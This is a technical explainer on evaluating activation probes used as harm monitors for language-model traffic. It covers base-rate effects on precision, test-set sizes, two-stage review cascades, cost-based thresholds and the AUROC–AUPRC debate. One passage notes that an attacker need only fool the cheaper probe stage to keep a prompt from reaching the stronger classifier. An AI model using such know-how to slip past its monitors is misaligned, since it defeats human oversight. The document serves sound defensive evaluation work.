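The symmetry that fixes the mean AUROC of random probes at 0.5 doesn't apply to these measures. Reversing a probe turns its lowest scores into its highest, and the TPR at 1% FPR after the reversal has no fixed relation to the TPR before it. At 1% FPR, chance TPR is also 1%, so a random probe with the wrong sign can fall at most one percentage point below chance, while one with the right sign can rise up to 99 points above it. The average TPR over random probes is therefore above 1% whenever the class means differ.

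Under the earlier approximation, a random probe has d′ = z√r, where z is now a random draw from a standard bell curve. Averaging the TPR over these draws gives

mean TPR at 1% FPR = Φ(−2.326/√(1 + r))

which is 1% for r = 0, 3% for r = 0.5, 5% for r = 1 and 9% for r = 2. The spread is wide as well. At r = 1, the upper edge of the random band is a TPR of about 36%, so a trained probe that catches 30% of harmful cases at an FPR of 1% would be inside it. To judge a trained probe by its TPR, partial AUROC or log-space AUROC, one should compute the same measure for the random probes and use that band.

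## Judging alarms when harmful cases are rare

Even a very good probe can raise mostly false alarms when few of the interactions it screens are harmful. Suppose a probe with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% screens a million interactions, 100 of which are harmful. It flags 95 of the harmful interactions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are real, so its precision is 0.94%, and a person reading the alarms would go through about 106 to find one harmful interaction.

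Under the equal-width model, a probe with these error rates has an AUROC of 0.9975, even though almost all its alarms are false. Accuracy is also misleading. The probe classifies about 99% of interactions correctly, but a probe that never flagged anything would classify about 99.99% correctly.

### From error rates to precision

Write π for the base rate. Out of N interactions, πN are harmful, and the probe flags TPR × πN of them. It also flags FPR × (1 − π)N of the harmless ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

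precision = π·TPR/(π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

The ratio of true to false alarms is even simpler:

true alarms/false alarms = π/(1 − π) × TPR/FPR

In the example, the odds that an interaction is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm multiplies them by 0.95/0.01 = 95, which is a lot of evidence but far too little to make harm likely. The same probe looks very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Precision at 95% TPR and 1% FPR | FPR at which half the alarms are true |
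|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (a balanced test set) | 99% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.0095% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 0.00095% |

The last column optimistically keeps the TPR at 95%, even though raising the threshold to lower the FPR also misses more harmful cases. Under the equal-width model, this probe reaches 50% precision only when it catches about 54 of the 100 harmful interactions, with 54 false alarms.

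Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, where two intrusions affect 20 of them. Even if the software detects every intrusion, only about two-thirds of its alarms are true at an FPR of 0.001%, and about 2% are true at an FPR of 0.1%. Lowering the TPR from 100% to 70% at an FPR of 0.001% reduces precision only from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such software can do.

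He also asked how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Nobody had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. This is a stronger reason to want high precision when people read the alarms than when another model does.

In practice the base rate is uncertain, and the number of alarms is little help in estimating it. With no harmful interactions, the probe would raise 10,000 alarms instead of 10,094, but an FPR of 1.01% instead of 1% would add back about that many. Reading a random sample of the alarms works better. A sample of 1,000 should contain about nine harmful interactions, whereas 1,000 interactions drawn from all traffic would probably contain none.

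### How many test cases a low FPR requires

A developer who wants half the alarms to be true at this base rate needs evidence that the FPR is below 0.0095%. The best possible test result is no false alarms on n harmless cases. If the true FPR is f, the chance of that result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on the FPR is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

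Setting 3/n to 0.0095% gives n ≈ 32,000. If the probe raises any false alarms in the test, the developer needs still more cases to support the same limit:

| False alarms in the test | Harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 66,000 |
| 5 | 111,000 |

Planning for the smallest test would be unwise because a good enough probe would probably fail it. For example, a probe with half the permitted FPR would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 32,000 cases and has only a 22% chance of raising none.

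Most test sets for probes are much smaller than this. Finding no false alarms on 1,000 harmless cases shows only that the FPR is probably below 0.3%. At an FPR of 0.3%, the precision in the example would be 3%.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the traffic the probe will see, so 32,000 prompts from a few templates would not be enough. Real traffic is the natural source, but at this base rate, 32,000 unlabelled interactions would include about three harmful ones. The probe should flag those, so someone has to read each flagged interaction before counting it as a false alarm. This takes little time because there should be only a few.

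Harmful test cases are harder to get than benign ones. If a probe catches 8 out of 10, the 95% interval for its TPR runs from about 44% to 97%. Catching 95 out of 100 narrows the interval to between 89% and 98%, but finding 100 harmful interactions by random sampling would mean labelling a million interactions. Developers usually write or generate harmful cases instead, so the measured TPR applies to real attacks only if they resemble those cases.

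Uncertainty about the TPR has a modest effect on precision. In the example, raising the TPR from 44% to 97% raises precision from 0.44% to 0.96%. The effect on safety is much larger, because the probe could miss anywhere from 3 to 56 harmful interactions.

### Passing alarms to a stronger reviewer

A precision below 1% is unacceptable if every alarm blocks a user, but it can be fine if an alarm only triggers a closer look. The probe in the example flags 10,094 of a million interactions, including 95 of the 100 harmful ones. A large language model or a person can then review only the flagged interactions.

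The table shows results for four thresholds, using the true positive rates from the equal-width model. We assume the reviewer recognises 90% of the harmful interactions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| FPR of the probe | Interactions to review | Harmful ones among them | Harmful caught after review | False alarms after review | Final precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,081 | 81 | 73 | 10 | 88% |
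| 1% | 10,094 | 95 | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| 5% | 50,094 | 99 | 89 | 500 | 15% |
| 10% | 100,090 | 99.6 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

The share of harmful interactions the whole system catches is the probe's TPR times the reviewer's TPR on the interactions the probe flags. Even with a perfect reviewer, the system can't catch a larger share than the probe does. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues caught about 43% of positive cases at an FPR of 1%, so a system using them at that FPR would catch at most about 43%. Under the equal-width model, allowing an FPR of 10% would raise that limit to about 81%.

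For the stronger probe in the table, going from 1% to 10% catches only about four more harmful interactions after review, while the workload and false alarms grow tenfold. A stricter reviewer could remove some of those false alarms but would also miss more harm. The 1% assumed for the reviewer is probably optimistic, because the harmless interactions that reach review are the ones that look most like harm.

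If a person spends two minutes on each interaction, 10,094 reviews take about 336 hours, or three and a half hours for each harmful interaction that the probe passed on. Language models are much cheaper. In their study of reusing a model's representations, Cunningham and colleagues give the cost as

total cost = cost of the probe + f × cost of the reviewer

where f is the share of harmless traffic that the probe passes on. They use an illustrative cost for the probe of 0.1% of the main model's computation. With a reviewer as expensive as the main model, the total is 1.1% at f = 1% and 10.1% at f = 10%. In their tests, putting a probe in front of their largest classifier cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

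The two stages together sometimes did slightly better than the large classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two make different mistakes, so the probe removes some interactions that the classifier would have wrongly flagged. They also warn that the gain may not hold against an attacker, who only has to fool the probe, the weaker stage, to keep a prompt from reaching the large classifier.

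Some systems send the reviewer only the uncertain cases. The system used by Kramár and colleagues clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and asks a language model about the rest. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. When harm is as rare as in the example, the upper threshold has to be very strict, since no reviewer checks the prompts above it.

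McKenzie and colleagues choose the cases whose scores rank closest to the median, then average the probe's and the language model's predictions for those cases. This makes sense on test sets with many positive cases. In traffic where 9,999 of 10,000 interactions are harmless, the median is an ordinary harmless score, so the range of scores selected for review would have to be much higher.

Checking what the first stage misses is very hard. In the example, five harmful interactions are hidden among the 989,906 that the probe did not flag. If someone reads 10,000 of these at random and finds nothing, the upper limit of 3/n still allows for nearly 300 missed interactions, about three times the total number of harmful ones. Running known attacks through the system and reviewing extra interactions that score just below the threshold are both more informative.

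### Setting the threshold by cost

The right amount of review depends on how costly a miss is. Let a review cost c and a missed harmful interaction cost C, and assume that the reviewer always recognises harm. If an interaction has probability p of being harmful, leaving it unreviewed costs pC on average. It should therefore go to review whenever

p > c/C

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the developer should review everything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. That is ten times the base rate, so the threshold belongs where a score is about ten times as common among harmful interactions as among harmless ones. For the probe in the example, the equal-width model gives these thresholds:

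| Cost of a miss, in reviews | FPR at the best threshold | Reviews | Harmful interactions missed | Precision of the alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08% | 900 | 21 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 5,200 | 8 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 23,600 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 80,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% |

The best threshold gives a precision below 10% in every row, so requiring half the alarms to be true would be a mistake if a miss is this much worse than a review. If an alarm blocks the user without a review, c has to include the harm to that user, and the threshold should be higher.

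People who set costs can easily confuse error rates with numbers of errors. Kramár and colleagues minimise a sum in which the FPR on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, their weights treat one miss as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, even though the FPR has the larger weight. This is because one percentage point of FPR means 9,999 false alarms per million interactions, while one percentage point of the miss rate means one missed interaction.

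If people can't agree on the costs, they can plot the lowest achievable loss for every cost ratio. *ROC Curves in Cost Space* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2013) discusses such cost curves as a way of finding suitable thresholds. Staff limits can also determine the threshold. A team that can review only 900 interactions per million has to use the threshold in the first row, whatever the cost of a miss.

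### Precision-recall curves and average precision

A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall, another name for TPR, on the horizontal axis at every threshold. Average precision summarises the curve in one number. It is the mean of the precision values at each harmful case down the ranking, and it estimates the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

In the nine-case example, the four harmful cases rank first, third, fourth and seventh. The precision at these ranks is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/7, so the average precision is 0.747, almost the same as the AUROC of 0.75. With ten copies of each harmless case, the AUROC stays at 0.75, but the precisions become 1/1, 2/12, 3/13 and 4/34, and the average precision falls to 0.379.

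A random ranking has roughly the same precision at every cutoff, equal to the share of harmful cases. The chance level for average precision is therefore the test set's base rate, and an average precision can't be interpreted without it. In the example, adding harmless cases lowers the base rate from 0.444 to 0.074. Average precision falls from 0.747 to 0.379, but rises from about 1.7 to 5.1 times chance.

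The probe that screens a million interactions has an average precision of about 0.54 under the equal-width model, compared with a chance level of 0.0001. On a balanced test set, its average precision would be 0.998. Average precision can be 0.54 even though precision at the chosen threshold is below 1%, because it averages over all thresholds, including very strict ones where nearly every alarm is true.

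One can calculate a precision-recall curve for any base rate from the TPR and FPR at each threshold, so the test set doesn't need the same ratio of harmful to harmless cases as the traffic. But it does need enough harmless cases. With 1,000 of them, each would stand for about 1,000 interactions in the example, so precision would be 100% until the first false alarm and at most 9% afterwards.

### The dispute over imbalanced data

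In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) recommend precision-recall curves when negatives far outnumber positives. In a simulation with 1,000 positive cases, one point on the ROC curve had a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 16%. That point gives 160 false alarms and a precision of about three-quarters with 1,000 negatives, but 1,600 false alarms and a precision of about one-quarter with 10,000 negatives, although the ROC curve looks the same.

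They also compared five programs that search a worm's genome for genes of a certain kind, using 111 positive and 13,444 negative cases. The program with the highest AUROC (0.886) had an AUPRC of 0.054, where chance level was 0.008. Another program had an AUROC of 0.772 but the highest AUPRC, 0.106. Anyone planning to test the top candidates in a laboratory would have reason to prefer the second program.

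McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that imbalance alone is no reason to prefer AUPRC. They show that both measures take the score of each positive case as a threshold and average something over these thresholds:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR/share of all cases flagged)

Dividing by the share of cases flagged gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where that share is small. In the nine-case example, a harmless case ranks just above a harmful one in two places. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80. Swapping the pair scored 0.8 and 0.7 raises the average precision from 0.747 to 0.830, but swapping the pair scored 0.4 and 0.3 raises it only to 0.771.

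McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. They recommend AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and for uses where misses are very harmful, because the threshold will be low. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top-ranked candidates go on to the next step, provided that fairness between groups isn't a concern. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

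Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation partly supports this reply. Two of their classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one ranked more positives at the top. That classifier also had a better precision-recall curve on the balanced data, so the difference came from where the errors fell in the ranking, not from the class ratio.

Imbalance still matters indirectly for safety probes. When harm is rare, a team with limited review time has to set a high threshold, so errors near the top of the ranking matter most. A team that can have a language model review 10% of traffic has less reason to prefer average precision. Comparisons between models don't depend on how high the scores are, so McDermott and colleagues also dismiss the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high. But a developer deciding whether a probe is good enough to deploy does need to know how high the scores are.

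They also raise a fairness concern, that selecting models by AUPRC can favour groups with more positives. They prove, under restrictive assumptions, that if one group's base rate is low enough, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will lie within the other group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting by AUPRC helped the 5% group much more, and in one version it lowered the 1% group's AUROC. On real datasets the effect was mild and not always present. If one kind of harmful request is much more common than another, choosing safety probes by average precision may similarly favour those that detect the common kind, even if the rare kind is more dangerous.

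### Hand's objection and the reply

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raises a different objection, that AUROC weights errors in a way that depends on the classifier being evaluated. If nobody knows how serious a miss is relative to a false alarm, one can consider many possible ratios, find the best threshold and its loss for each, and average the losses. The weight given to each ratio should depend on the problem, but Hand shows that AUROC corresponds to an average whose weights depend on the classifier's own scores. He compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person.

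The effect can be large in the equal-width model. With balanced classes and a gap of one standard deviation (an AUROC of 0.76), 96% of the weight falls on cost ratios between 1:10 and 10:1. With a gap of three standard deviations (an AUROC of 0.98), only 22% does. The two AUROCs, if read as average losses, therefore weight the cost ratios differently.

Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that it has become widely used. The original default weights are highest where the two errors are equally bad, and only 0.03% of the weight falls on cases where a miss is more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so the default is a poor fit for rare and serious harms. Hand advises researchers who have views about how bad each error is to use their own weights and to report the default as well.

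Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that Hand's objection doesn't affect the ordinary meaning of AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one. That definition is the same for every classifier. Hand's argument applies only when someone reads AUROC as an average loss, and it assumes that people always choose the best threshold.

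Flach and colleagues drop that assumption. They pick a test case at random and use its score as the threshold, and they give equal weight to all values of a quantity that combines the costs with the class sizes. The expected loss is then

expected loss = (1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4

The weights no longer depend on the classifier, so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. Even a perfect ranking has a loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

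The reply shows that AUROC can be a consistent average of losses, but not that this average matters. A threshold taken from a random case flags half of all cases on average, which would be 500,000 interactions in the example. For people who want to assume the best thresholds, Flach and colleagues suggest the area under the cost curve as a simpler alternative to the H measure. Neither average replaces an estimate of the loss at the costs and base rate a developer expects.

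### When AUROC is the better choice

AUROC is most useful early on, when a researcher has few harmful cases and no deployment in mind. With 10 harmful and 1,000 harmless test cases, the TPR can change only in steps of ten percentage points, and its confidence interval is very wide. The 1,000 harmless cases are also too few to show that the FPR is below 0.3%. AUROC uses the order of all 10,000 harmful-harmless pairs, and for a true value of 0.90 its standard error is around 0.05 to 0.065. With that much error, a researcher can tell a useful layer from a useless one but can't settle small differences.

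AUROC also stays the same when the base rate changes, as long as the kinds of cases within each class don't change. Researchers can therefore compare results from a balanced test set and a very unbalanced one, which they can't do with average precision. The base rate of a harm such as deliberate deception by a model may be unknown, or may change with the next model, which would make any precision reported today out of date. Researchers using AUROC also don't have to choose a threshold, error costs or an FPR range, which could favour their own probe.

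The strongest argument for using AUROC in these early decisions is that they often don't depend on the exact threshold. If one probe's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, that probe has a higher AUROC and is better at every base rate and every relative weighting of misses and false alarms. AUROC can mislead when the curves cross, which Hand considers likely for classifiers of similar quality.

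In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes with only 1 to 10 positive examples and tested whether adding many negative examples works better than using equal numbers of each. On balanced test sets, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam emails and 0.055 for dishonest answers. They also raised the TPR at an FPR of 1% by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively.

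On spam text messages, the extra training negatives raised the email probes' average AUROC by 0.012 but lowered their TPR at an FPR of 1% by 3.1 percentage points. Keeping the extra negatives might still be a reasonable choice when selecting a training method for further research, but anyone about to deploy the probe as an alarm for text messages would want to check the TPR first.
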